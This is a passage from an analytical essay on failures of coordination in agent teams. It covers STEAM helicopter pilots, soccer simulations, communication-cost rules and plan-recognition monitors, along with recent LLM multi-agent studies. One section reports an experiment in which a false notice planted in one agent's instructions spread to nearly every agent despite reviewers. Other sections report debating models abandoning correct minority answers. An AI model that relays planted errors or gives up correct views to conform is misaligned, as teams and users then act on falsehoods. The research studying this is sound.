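It is harder to decide who was to blame. The attacker that flew on acted sensibly given its beliefs. Its teammates had detected the way-point and said nothing, but Kaminka and Tambe explain that pilots may assume a landmark within everyone's visual range is visible to all, and so not mention it. Pilots also have a reason to stay silent in hostile territory, where using the radio puts them at risk. One could blame the designers for allowing the assumption about visibility, but constant reporting would have been impractical, and in some of the other failures the radio broke.

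We can say that the relationship failed without answering any of these questions. This is useful to the pilots, who can notice that they are following different plans long before anyone knows whose sensor is at fault. However, knowing that the team failed is not enough to determine who should have acted differently.

### How soon a difference becomes a failure

On a strict reading, any disagreement over a belief the team must share is a failure from the moment it arises. Kaminka and Tambe support this in both papers. In 1998 they call a difference in team plans a certain sign that coordination has failed, because STEAM requires members to start and end each team plan by mutual belief.

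A more tolerant reading fits Levesque and colleagues better. Their weak goal allows for private discoveries, and they stress that the collective behaviour does not break down when a member makes one. On this reading, failure begins when that member does not make the discovery mutually believed.

The strict reading, which counts every difference in belief as a failure of the team, has the odd consequence that nearly every success includes a failure. This is because one member will usually notice before the others that the team has reached its goal. In the convoy, B would cause a failure of the team by recognising his own street.

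The tolerant reading also has an odd consequence, as the way-point case shows. The attacker with the broken sensor had discovered nothing, so it had nothing to report. The scout and the other attacker had the duty to inform it, so the two who failed were the pilots whose beliefs were correct. But if they assumed that everyone could see the way-point, they also believed that their arrival was already mutually believed. They then no longer had the goal of telling anyone, like the driver who sounds his horn and wrongly assumes that it was heard. In that case, the team split up even though no pilot broke its own commitments.

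Anyone using the tolerant reading therefore has to check whether the team came to share the belief, and not just whether each member did what it thought it owed the others. The reading also needs a deadline, because the definition only requires a member to want the team to reach mutual belief eventually, which would allow a pilot to report the way-point an hour later.

Kaminka and Tambe measured the delay in their soccer teams by recording how long it took, after the first player in a sub-team chose a new team plan, for the whole sub-team to agree on a plan again. The mean of these times over a game is the team's average time to agreement. It is 0 for a perfect team and 6,000 for a team that disagrees from start to finish, since a game lasts 6,000 ticks of the simulator's clock.

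They tested their 1997 and 1998 teams against the same opponent, with and without communication. The 1997 team played about 15 games in each condition, and the 1998 team played 30.

| | With communication | Without communication |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 team: time to agreement, goalies | 5.79 | 32.80 |
| 1997 team: time to agreement, defenders | 6.81 | 57.5 |
| 1997 team: average goal difference | −3.38 | −4.36 |
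| 1998 team: time to agreement, goalies | 3.65 | 13.28 |
| 1998 team: time to agreement, defenders | 3.98 | 12.99 |
| 1998 team: average goal difference | −1.53 | −2.13 |

Even with communication, the better team took about four ticks to agree. If every disagreement counts as a failure, the team failed repeatedly in every game. That is hard to accept as a judgment of the team, although the rule is sensible for a program that monitors for problems.

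These findings are also relevant to the objection that many disagreements do no harm. Without communication, the 1998 players took more than three times as long to agree, but the change in their results was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), while the change in the 1997 team's results was (p = 0.032). Kaminka and Tambe think the 1998 players depended less on messages because they were better at observing the game.

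This is only weak evidence that the extra disagreement was harmless. The 1998 team still did worse by 0.6 of a goal per game, and 30 games may be too few to detect an effect of that size. Kaminka and Tambe also leave open whether time to agreement is correlated with performance.

Still, the objection seems right about many cases, and it is compatible with the argument, which establishes that a relation required by the plan does not hold but not that this does any damage. How long a team can disagree without harm depends on the task. Four robots putting down a table have almost no time, so the strict reading is correct for them. A soccer team has a few seconds, and a team writing a report may have days. I would therefore read "failure" strictly when deciding whether to check on a teammate, and tolerantly when judging how well the team is working.

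### Dissent as information

When teammates differ, they can learn something they would not otherwise learn. A driver who sees the car ahead swerve can infer that there is an obstacle she cannot see. The attacker in the air could likewise have learned from its teammate's landing.

This does not mean that members should simply copy whoever differs from them. Kaminka and Tambe compare their method with imitation, which would have made the attacker with the faulty sensor land in the right place. But it would also have made an attacker with a working sensor copy a teammate with a faulty one and fly past the way-point. In both cases, imitation removes the disagreement, which is the evidence that something is wrong.

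Debates between language models give some idea of how often a group discards a correct dissenting view. In these debates, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and may then revise their own. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks, including medical, financial and ethical questions and programming problems. They analysed the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer, and compared them with 500 that ended with a right one.

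They also tracked whether groups kept the initial majority's answer on six sets of questions. Groups with a correct majority nearly always kept its answer, but only about a third of those with a wrong majority corrected it. In 13.5% of debates, a minority started with the correct answer but the group ended with a wrong one, while in only 5.8% did a correct minority change the group's answer. The gap was widest for ethical questions, at 28.8% against 1.9%.

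Following the majority is reasonable if the majority is usually right, but here it started out wrong in about 61% of debates. When a correct minority gave in, the agents ended their disagreement but failed at their task.

This objection does not show that a team can do without shared beliefs, because the debaters still needed to agree on what the question was and, at the end, on what to submit. They did not need to agree on the answer while they were still discussing it, so a difference over the answer in the first round is not a failure, unlike a difference between pilots over whether they have arrived. Even when a difference is a failure, the quickest way to remove it may do more harm than the difference itself. A team can also decide that a disagreement is not worth arguing about.

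### Agreement on a falsehood

A team whose members all share a false belief still passes the consistency test, as three pilots do when they all miss the way-point. Recent work on language models calls this false consensus. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways it arises. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, much as three helicopters with the same type of sensor might all miss a landmark in fog. Agents also conform to what the others appear to think, and each one that does so strengthens the apparent consensus.

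*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines false consensus more exactly. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. A team has reached false consensus when its members' average probability of adoption rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. This is closer to "most members believe p" than to mutual belief, since it does not cover what the agents believe about each other.

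To see how an error spreads, researchers planted one in teams of three or four agents, using six common software frameworks. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, placed in the instructions of the agent that first received the team's work. In five of the frameworks, every agent adopted the error. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer or quality checker, but this did not reliably stop the error.

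The experiment may make the agents look more gullible than they are, since language models learn to follow their instructions and the other agents probably had little reason to doubt a routine notice. Still, the experiment shows that appointing a reviewer is not enough if the reviewer works from the same mistaken information as the rest of the team.

Where the error started also mattered. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error planted with the coordinator reached the whole team, while one planted with an ordinary worker had an adoption rate of only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

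Xie and colleagues model the early spread with two numbers. Let β be the chance that an agent that has adopted the error passes it to a given reader in one round, and let δ be the chance that an agent drops the error. If each of n agents reads the messages of all the others, a small error grows when

β(n − 1) > δ

In a test with five agents, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. This makes the left side 1.48, far above the right side. But the agents were passing on a meaningless codeword, which they had no reason to object to, so δ could be higher for a false claim.

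The general form of the condition replaces n − 1 with the network's spectral radius, which is zero for a chain in which messages only travel forwards. The condition therefore predicts no growth in such a chain, yet the planted error reached 89% and 100% of agents in the two frameworks arranged as chains. An error can spread through a whole chain without multiplying, because each agent only has to pass it on once.

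Xie and colleagues argue that errors become harder to correct with time. Their evidence is that corrections at steps 2, 4 and 6 came after an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, respectively. Later corrections therefore leave more work to check, as one would expect, but these figures do not show that they are less likely to succeed.

Different kinds of agents can mislead each other too. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) gave a mixed team of six agents 1,317 factual questions and had them discuss each one for five rounds. Without safeguards, the discussion amplified unsupported claims by a factor of 1.34. A defence that checked claims against outside sources, gave less weight to unreliable agents and isolated some of them reduced the factor to 1.08, and accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%.

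*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports simulations of much larger populations, of up to 10,000 agents, in which populations based on four of eight models confidently adopted false claims. The network's connectivity did not explain the outcome. This does not contradict the results for teams with a coordinator, which concern where a single error enters a small team.

Successful and unsuccessful groups differ more in how often they agree too early or misunderstand the question than in how often they make reasoning mistakes. Pitre and colleagues found reasoning mistakes in 35% of both successful and failed debates. But the agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and they stuck to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. Part of this gap may come from the labelling. A language model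 labelled the successful debates without knowing how they had ended, whereas the labels for failed debates came from summaries of what had gone wrong. The debaters were also open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

Giving the agents access to evidence reduced failures more than adding agents did. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the agents look up documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not reduce failures significantly, and the larger teams more often suppressed a minority that had the correct answer.

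## Keeping beliefs shared: what to tell teammates and when

The theory of joint intentions requires a member who learns that the team's goal is settled to inform the others, but it doesn't account for the drawbacks of sending the message. For helicopter pilots near an enemy, every radio call takes time and adds risk. Tambe therefore gave STEAM's pilots a rule for weighing that time and risk against the harm of staying silent.

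### Starting a plan together

The pilots start a team plan with a version of Smith and Cohen's exchange of requests and confirmations:

1. The team leader broadcasts its commitment to the plan, and repeats the broadcast if the team has not formed a joint intention within a time limit.
2. The other members wait for the leader's message and then broadcast their own commitments, one after another.
3. Once every member has done so, the joint intention is in place and they begin.

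A team of eight needs at least eight broadcasts to start one plan this way, and the attack mission has 17 team plans, though some involve only a sub-team. Tambe left negotiation out of STEAM and relied on the leader to settle disagreements, so a member that would have preferred another plan still adopts the leader's choice.

### The rule for ending a plan

Ending a team plan takes only one message. When a pilot comes to believe something that ends the plan, and its copy of the team state does not yet contain that belief, it considers broadcasting it. It does so only if

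τ · Cmt > Cc

- **τ** is the probability that the team does not already have common knowledge of the fact.
- **Cmt** is the penalty for miscoordinated termination, when some members stop and others carry on.
- **Cc** is the cost of the message.

To derive the rule, let B be the team's reward for ending the plan together. If the pilot speaks, the team gets B − Cc, assuming the message arrives. If the pilot stays silent, the team gets B with probability 1 − τ and B − Cmt with probability τ, for an average of B − τ · Cmt. Speaking is better when B − Cc > B − τ · Cmt, which simplifies to τ · Cmt > Cc.

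STEAM uses only the values low, medium and high, but some made-up numbers illustrate the rule:

| Event | τ | Cmt | τ · Cmt | Cc | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team reaches a way-point in clear weather | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | Stay silent |
| The team reaches a way-point in poor visibility | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | Speak |
| A pilot sees an enemy tank on the route in clear weather | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 2 | Speak |

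Tambe's pilots made the same three decisions. When one pilot sees a tank, the others have probably seen it too, but the damage if they have not is so large that the message is worth sending. The pilot also includes the tank's position and direction, because the team needs them for its next plan, evading the tank.

The first row fits the earlier case of the attacker with the faulty sensor, because STEAM sets τ low whenever pilots are in the same place. With the numbers in the table, the other pilots would have spoken only if they had thought the chance that someone had missed the way-point was more than one in five.

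The pilots use a similar rule to decide when to go through the starting protocol. They go through it only if γ · Cme > Cc, where γ is the probability that the team lacks a joint commitment to the plan and Cme is the penalty for going ahead without one. If the same pilots have just finished a plan together and only one next plan is available, γ is low and they begin without the protocol. γ is high if some of them took no part in the previous plan.

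A pilot may also be unsure whether an event ends the plan at all, for example if the tank may be too far away to matter. Let δ be the probability that it does end the plan, and let Cn be the nuisance cost of a false alarm. The pilot then speaks if

δ · τ · Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) · Cn

If δ is 0.3 and Cn is 20 in the tank example, the left side is 3 and the right side is 16, so the pilot should not tell the others to abandon the route. STEAM also allows a weaker message that warns of a threat without ending the plan. This warning has no nuisance cost, but it has less benefit if the threat is real.

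### Cautious and reckless teams

Tambe compared a "balanced" team that followed these rules with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" team that communicated only when the penalty for miscoordination was high. The balanced and cautious teams both completed the helicopter attack under six sets of conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, the cautious team's simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because its members failed to send one necessary message.

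In a second mission, escorting transport helicopters, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, but it failed when Tambe made the transports reach the meeting point late. The balanced team coped with both versions, but evidently sent more messages than it needed in the first. We can't tell from this experiment how many more, because nobody had worked out the best possible policy.

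### The team decision problem

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) built a model for comparing teamwork rules with the best possible policy. In their test case, an escort and a transport helicopter fly to the same destination, with an enemy radar somewhere on the way. The escort can destroy the radar. The transport has to fly low, at half speed, until it learns that the radar is gone.

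| Component | Meaning | In the test case |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | The positions of the helicopters and the radar |
| A | Actions | Flying, flying low, destroying the radar |
| Σ | Messages | "The radar is destroyed", which only the escort can send |
| P | How likely each action is to lead from one state to another | Flying low moves the transport half a position |
| Ω | Possible observations | Seeing the radar destroyed, or seeing nothing |
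| O | How likely each observation is | The transport's chance of seeing the radar destroyed |
| B | Belief states | Everything a helicopter has seen and heard so far |
| R | A reward that the whole team shares | Points for time spent at the destination, minus the cost of messages |

At each step, the members observe the world, update their beliefs, send messages, update their beliefs again and act. A policy specifies which message or action a member chooses in each belief state. The value of a policy is the total reward the team can expect from it over a fixed number of steps.

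In this model, mutual belief is worth having only if it increases the reward. It is easy to establish because Pynadath and Tambe assume that every message arrives instantly and that everyone knows this. One message is therefore enough, and the coordinated attack problem does not arise.

Joint intentions theory then becomes a simple communication policy in which an agent tells its teammates as soon as it believes the team has achieved its goal. Pynadath and Tambe attribute this version to Jennings. Under STEAM's policy, the agent tells them only if τ · Cmt > Cc, where τ is the probability that the teammates don't already know, Cmt is the cost of miscoordination if they aren't told, and Cc is the cost of communicating.

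### How hard it is to find the best policy

The difficulty of finding the best policy depends on what members can observe and what penalty their messages carry. In the table below, P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. NP, PSPACE and NEXP are successively larger classes, and the hardest problems in NEXP provably take longer than polynomial time. Each entry means that finding the best policy is among the hardest problems in that class.

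| | Each member can tell the state of the world | Members could tell by pooling what they observe | Even pooled observations may not be enough | Nobody observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages at a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

When messages are free, no policy beats having every member report everything they observe. A fully informed team can work out what each member would have done under a policy that shared less and do the same, so the extra information cannot hurt. A team that shares everything faces the same problem as a single agent with many sensors.

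When sending a message carries a penalty, the designer must also work out what each member should do given what the others may or may not have seen. In general, this is as hard as planning for a team that can't send messages.

These results are about how hard it is to find the best policy, and an easier problem does not mean a better team. Switching off every sensor would lower the problem's complexity from NEXP to NP, but the team would then have to act without observing anything.

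### What the helicopter experiment found

Since the best policy is so hard to find in general, Pynadath and Tambe also derived a rule for a single decision. At the moment when a member first learns that the team has achieved its goal, let

Δ = (expected reward if it tells the others now) − (expected reward if it never tells them)

The member should speak if Δ is zero or more. STEAM's rule approximates this by using single numbers for τ and Cmt, whereas the exact calculation covers every possible past and future. The exact calculation takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it is still far quicker than searching all the policies.

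In the experiment, the escort has to decide whether to report that it has destroyed the radar. The transport may have seen this for itself, with probability

λ · e^(−d(1 − λ))

where d is its distance from the radar and λ, the observability, runs from 0 to 1. For example, if λ is 0.7 and the radar is two positions away, the chance is about 0.38. Pynadath and Tambe varied both λ and the cost of a message from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 combinations. The table shows how much expected reward each policy lost compared with the single-decision rule.

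| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always report (Jennings) | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low penalty for miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium penalty for miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always reporting and never reporting were about equally bad on average. Always reporting did worst when the message cost was high and the transport could easily see what had happened, while never reporting did worst when the cost was low and the transport could see little. For example, if λ is 1 and the message cost is 1, an escort that always reports incurs that full cost to tell the transport what it already knows.

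STEAM mostly followed the better of the two. It lost reward because it either always reported or never did for a given λ and message cost, whereas the right choice also depends on how far the transport still has to go. In the model, a report saves the transport nine steps if the radar was at the first position on the route, but only five if it was at the eighth. With the medium penalty, STEAM also tended to send too many messages when message cost was high and the transport could see little. Researchers had already seen this in a more realistic simulation and treated it as an isolated oddity.

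The averages give equal weight to all 121 combinations, but real missions would not be spread evenly across them. If using the radio carries almost no penalty, the results for that part of the range are a better guide for the designer, and always reporting does well there.

The single-decision rule came close to the best policy, falling short by 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most. It took less than 5 seconds to compute, while the search for the best policy always took more than 150 minutes. When the transport could see well, the best policy had the escort wait one step after destroying the radar and send a message only if the transport was still flying slowly. Nobody had programmed the escort to watch the transport before deciding whether to send a message; the search found that strategy.

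### When to inform at once

Informing the team at once is the right choice for a single decision if Δ is never negative when a member learns that the goal has been achieved. This is always true when sending a message carries no penalty, and also when the penalty is small compared with the work that uninformed members would waste. If everyone can see that the goal has been achieved, any message that carries a penalty is wasteful.

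In many of the 121 combinations, the single-decision rule sent less than one message per mission on average, so the transport sometimes never learned that the radar was gone. Pynadath and Tambe conclude that attaining mutual belief is not optimal in those cases. Tambe had earlier defended selective communication by arguing that joint intentions theory requires a commitment to reaching mutual belief, not a message every time. That defense works if the transport sees the explosion for itself, but not if the escort stays silent for good because a message costs too much, since the escort has then given up on mutual belief. To permit this silence, the team would have to include the cost of messages in q, the condition under which members may drop their commitment.

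### What better perception can replace

In Kaminka and Tambe's soccer experiment, losing communication lengthened the average time to agreement much more for the 1997 team than for the 1998 team. The 1997 goalies took 27 ticks longer and the defenders about 51, while the 1998 goalies and defenders took 9 or 10 ticks longer. All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

In STEAM's terms, the 1998 players' better perception lowered τ, which made each message less valuable. The times to agreement support this explanation better than the scores do. Without communication, the two teams did worse by about 1.0 and 0.6 goals per game. These drops are not very different, although only the first was statistically significant.

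Better perception did not fully replace communication, since the 1998 goalies without messages took 13.28 ticks to agree, more than twice as long as the 1997 goalies with messages. But the 1998 team without messages still lost by fewer goals than the 1997 team with messages, so agreeing quickly is evidently only a small part of playing well.

### Language-model agents that predict their teammates

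A designer using STEAM has to supply the costs and much of the knowledge behind τ by hand. In *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) leave this judgement to the language model. Their system, CoBel-World, has each agent record two kinds of belief:

- **Zero-order:** Alice believes that Bob is holding a banana.
- **First-order:** Alice believes that Bob believes that the apple is in the bedroom.

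Alice updates these beliefs from what she sees and what Bob tells her, and uses them to predict what he will do next. If she expects their plans to conflict, or thinks one of them knows something the other doesn't, she sends a message. Otherwise she continues the task. Unlike STEAM's rule, this procedure assigns no explicit penalty to sending a message.

Wang and colleagues tested pairs of agents on moving objects and doing chores in simulated homes. They compared CoBel-World with CoELA, whose agents write a message before each plan, and CaPo, whose agents talk when certain events occur. With GPT-4o as the language model, CoBel-World completed 85% of the moving tasks, compared with 81% for CoELA and 79% for CaPo. It used about 900 tokens (words or parts of words) on messages per task, compared with 2,500 for CoELA and 4,400 for CaPo. Across three language models and both kinds of task, it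 used 64–79% fewer message tokens and was 4–28% more efficient than the strongest competing system.

The belief reasoning seems to be responsible for most of the gain. When the researchers removed it, the average chore took 68 steps instead of 52, which was slower than either rival. However, they counted only the tokens in messages, and predicting a teammate's beliefs takes tokens too, so the total saving may be much smaller or zero. The model can also invent a belief that its teammate does not hold and then plan around it.

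### What a message has to contain

STEAM's pilots report facts, such as the position of a tank. Language-model agents often exchange conclusions instead, which can leave out what a teammate needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one was delivered. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can work out whether the connectors match if they tell each other the types.

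In a fuller version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and passing on the facts gave it in all 60. Probabilities were enough when each agent had an independent sensor reading of the same machine. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) found in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that agents did better by exchanging probabilities than proposed actions, but that this advantage could disappear if the probabilities were biased.

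Asking first can also help. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a table of up to 64 entries and the other needed one of them. With a limit of 64 tokens, the pair answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent first said which entry it needed, and 74 when the first agent had to send what it could without knowing which entry was needed. Writing the table more compactly removed this difference.

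An agent may receive a complete message and still not form the right belief. When an agent received a full table of 1,024 entries, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when it had more room to reason. Pynadath and Tambe's assumption that a message immediately creates mutual belief is therefore too strong for these agents, even over a perfect channel.

### Keeping shared files consistent

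Many language-model agents work on the same files or database, and can learn what the others have done by reading it. What they have read may then go out of date while they are still thinking. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many apparent failures of communication are really failures of concurrency control, the methods that databases use to keep simultaneous users from interfering with each other. They describe several kinds of failure:

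- **Stale read:** one agent reads a file and writes code that calls a function in it, while another agent renames the function.
- **Lost update:** two agents edit copies of the same file, and the second to save overwrites the first one's work.
- **Stale correction:** an agent starts on a plan before a correction to the plan reaches it.

Yang and colleagues propose that designers build in protection against these conflicts from the start. Databases offer two standard methods. With locking, an agent reserves a file and the others wait. With optimistic control, everyone works freely, and an agent whose information has gone out of date has to start again. Both cause long delays when an agent thinks for minutes at a time. They leave thorough testing of their proposal to future work, but cite a study of coding agents in which separate working copies, checked when merged, achieved 63.3%. Agents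 sharing one workspace achieved 55.5%, below the 57.2% of a single agent.

It is unclear how common these failures are in practice. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a rate of 90% in one arrangement of a planner, an executor and a monitor, but says this does not show how often they occur in deployed systems. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes a system that automatically infers what each agent has read, cites an earlier finding that consistency errors account for 23–31% of failures in one popular framework.

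In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested a method for slow-thinking agents. In one test run, agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version of a program, while agent B had to make a trial copy of one of those services. A listed the services before B's copy existed, and B copied the faulty version before A repaired it. Both reported success, but the trial copy was still faulty.

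CoAgent fixes an order among the agents in advance but lets them work at the same time. The result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order. If one agent changes something that a second agent has already read, the system notifies the second agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. The system undoes changes made in the wrong order.

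On ten tasks chosen to cause conflicts, agents with no coordination succeeded in only 13% of trials. CoAgent came within 5% of the accuracy of agents working one at a time, ran 1.4 times as fast, and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as working one at a time. Restarting after each conflict was 0.93 times as fast and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

CoAgent does not need to estimate τ as STEAM does, because it has a record of which agents read the old version. Agents do not acknowledge its notifications, so they do not reach mutual belief. CoAgent needs only the notified agent to respond correctly, and in Lyu and colleagues' tests that agent misjudged whether the change mattered in 5% of trials. The method also covers only what agents read from the shared files. If two agents disagree about whether the job is finished and neither has recorded its view there,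 CoAgent will not notify them of the disagreement.

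## Detecting that team members disagree

Unlike CoAgent, a helicopter pilot has no record of what its teammates have learned, and it cannot ask them if its radio has failed. But it can often see the other helicopters, whose movements depend on the plans they are following. Kaminka and Tambe gave their pilots a program that infers these plans from visible behaviour (plan recognition) and then checks whether they match. The program needs no help from the teammates, but some plans produce similar visible behaviour and are hard to distinguish.

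### From behaviour to plans

The plan-recognition program, RESL, keeps a copy of the plan hierarchy for each teammate and works through it in three steps:

1. It compares what the pilot sees with the behaviour that each plan would produce. A helicopter sitting on the ground, for example, matches a simple plan called just-wait.
2. It marks each matching plan, along with the plans above it in the tree.
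3. It rules out any plan whose sub-plans all fail to match.

This leaves every path through the tree that could explain what the teammate is doing, often more than one. Suppose all three pilots have detected the way-point and correctly switched from fly-flight-plan (F) to wait-at-point (W). The scout is flying ahead at low altitude, which fits both W and F. The two attackers have landed, which fits both W and ordered-halt (H), a plan for landing at once on orders from headquarters.

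An outside observer therefore has two possible plans to consider for each of the three pilots, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hypotheses about the team. The table lists them, with the scout's plan first, then attacker 1's, then attacker 2's.

| The attackers' plans | If the scout is following W | If the scout is following F |
|---|---|---|
| Both W | (W,W,W) | (F,W,W) |
| Attacker 1 W, attacker 2 H | (W,W,H) | (F,W,H) |
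| Attacker 1 H, attacker 2 W | (W,H,W) | (F,H,W) |
| Both H | (W,H,H) | (F,H,H) |

A pilot has fewer hypotheses to consider because it knows its own plan. If the first attacker is the observer, only the four hypotheses with W in the middle remain.

For each hypothesis, the program compares the pilots' plans from the top of the hierarchy down. At the top, all three are carrying out execute-mission, so it moves down to the level of F, W and H. If their team plans differ there, it has found a disagreement. Otherwise, it goes down another level, and it stops when it reaches individual plans, where members are allowed to differ.

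### Choosing a hypothesis by coherence

The eight hypotheses give conflicting answers. According to (W,W,W) the team agrees, while according to (F,W,H) all three pilots are doing different things. Kaminka and Tambe rank the hypotheses by coherence, which is the number of agents divided by the number of different plans:

- (W,W,W) has three agents and one plan, so its coherence is 3/1 = 3.
- (W,W,H) has three agents and two plans, so its coherence is 3/2 = 1.5.
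- (F,W,H) has three agents and three plans, so its coherence is 3/3 = 1.

Their program picks the most coherent hypothesis and breaks ties at random. They reason that pilots who are trying to work together should agree more often than they disagree. Engineers do something similar when they prefer the explanation of a breakdown that involves the fewest faults.

A monitor that follows this rule raises an alarm only if no single team plan could explain everyone's behaviour. Kaminka and Tambe also tried the opposite rule, which picks the least coherent hypothesis. Under that rule, the monitor raises an alarm unless each member's behaviour fits only one plan and that plan is the same for all members.

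### What the two rules guarantee

Detection is sound if every alarm marks a real disagreement, and complete if every real disagreement raises an alarm. Kaminka and Tambe prove three theorems about a single agent that monitors a team without sub-teams. They assume that the plans the monitoring agent considers possible for each member always include that member's true plan.

**Choosing the most coherent hypothesis is sound**, meaning that it never raises a false alarm. If everyone is following the same plan P, the monitor's list includes the hypothesis (P, P, …, P), and no hypothesis can be more coherent. The monitor therefore picks either this hypothesis or an equally coherent one, in which everyone also follows a single plan, and raises no alarm. But it can miss a real disagreement when some shared plan happens to fit what it observes.

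Choosing the least coherent hypothesis is complete. Suppose two members are following different plans. The true hypothesis, which is on the list, then contains a disagreement. The monitor picks either that hypothesis or one that is no more coherent, which must also contain a disagreement. It therefore raises an alarm whenever members disagree, but it may also raise one when they agree.

No deterministic rule based on coherence alone is both sound and complete. Two agents and two plans are enough to prove this. Suppose agent A is following plan P₁ and watching agent B, who behaves identically under P₁ and P₂.

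1. Suppose that B is also following P₁. A's hypotheses are (P₁,P₁) and (P₁,P₂). A sound rule must choose (P₁,P₁), because the other choice would be a false alarm.
2. Now suppose that B is following P₂. B looks no different, so A has the same two hypotheses. A complete rule must choose (P₁,P₂), because the other choice would miss the disagreement.
3. A deterministic rule always makes the same choice from the same hypotheses, so it is wrong in one of the two situations.

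A cannot see anything that distinguishes the two situations, so ranking the hypotheses by something other than coherence would not help. Kaminka and Tambe stated this result in *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK* (1999) for any method that uses no outside knowledge. Choosing at random would not help either, since A would then sometimes be wrong in each situation. A has to get more information, for instance by asking B.

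A monitor that applies both rules needs to ask about a disagreement only when the rules give different answers. Team members certainly disagree if even the most coherent hypothesis contains a disagreement, and they certainly agree if even the least coherent hypothesis contains none.

All this assumes that the true plan is on the monitor's list. Kaminka and Tambe say this was generally the case in their helicopter and soccer simulations, where they had the agents' own plan hierarchies. If an agent carries out a plan in a way that the monitor's copy of the hierarchy does not predict, the monitor may remove the true plan from its list, and then even the sound rule can raise a false alarm.

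The guarantees are also reversed when the team's rule is that members must differ. If pilots must take turns to shoot, for example, the team fails when two pilots' plans match. A monitor that picks the most coherent hypothesis will then catch every failure but raise false alarms, while one that picks the least coherent will raise no false alarms but miss some failures.

### Eight variants of the way-point case

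Kaminka and Tambe tested both rules on the incident in which one attacker missed the way-point and flew on. They ran all eight combinations of pilots detecting or missing the way-point, first with attacker 1 as the monitor and then with the scout in that role.

| Who detects the way-point | Do they disagree? | Attacker 1, most coherent | Attacker 1, least coherent | Scout, most coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
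| All three | No | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
| Attacker 2 and the scout | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Attacker 1 and the scout | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| The scout only | Yes | **Missed** | Alarm | Alarm |
| Both attackers only | Yes | **Missed** | Alarm | Alarm |
| Attacker 2 only | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Attacker 1 only | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Nobody | No | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |

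With the most coherent hypothesis, attacker 1 caught four of the six disagreements. It missed the two in which the attackers agreed with each other and only the scout differed. The scout flies forward under both plan F and plan W, so attacker 1 could not tell which plan the scout was following and assumed that it agreed with the attackers.

With the least coherent hypothesis, attacker 1 detected every disagreement but also raised false alarms in the two cases where all the pilots agreed. It therefore raised an alarm in all eight cases, which is no more useful than always asking. If it applied both rules, attacker 1 could be certain of a disagreement in four cases and would have to check only in the other four.

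The scout caught all six disagreements without a false alarm, using only the most coherent hypothesis. It can tell the plans apart by watching the attackers, who fly under F and land under W. If both attackers miss the way-point, for instance, they cannot detect the disagreement themselves, but the scout sees them flying beside it when they should be on the ground.

### The lost message

Kaminka and Tambe's other test case began after all three pilots had reached the way-point. The scout found the enemy and radioed the attackers to come forward. All three should then have switched from W to join-scout (J), in which the scout stops and the attackers fly to it. One attacker never received the message, so it stayed on the ground indefinitely while the other two continued the mission.

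*Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* (Kaminka and Bowling, 2002) works through what the stranded attacker could have inferred. The attacker knows its own plan is W. It sees the other attacker flying, which fits F or J, and the scout on the ground, which fits J or H.

| Stranded attacker | Other attacker | Scout | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | F | J | 1 |
| W | F | H | 1 |
| W | J | J | 1.5 |
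| W | J | H | 1 |

All four hypotheses contain a disagreement, so the attacker can be certain that something is wrong even though it never heard the message. In this case, the most coherent hypothesis is also the true one.

Kaminka and Tambe tested five variants of this case. In three of them the pilots disagree, because the message fails to reach one attacker, the other attacker or both. In the other two they agree, either because everyone switches to J or because the scout never finds an enemy and everyone stays in W. Each pilot, when acting as the monitor, detected all three disagreements using the most coherent hypothesis.

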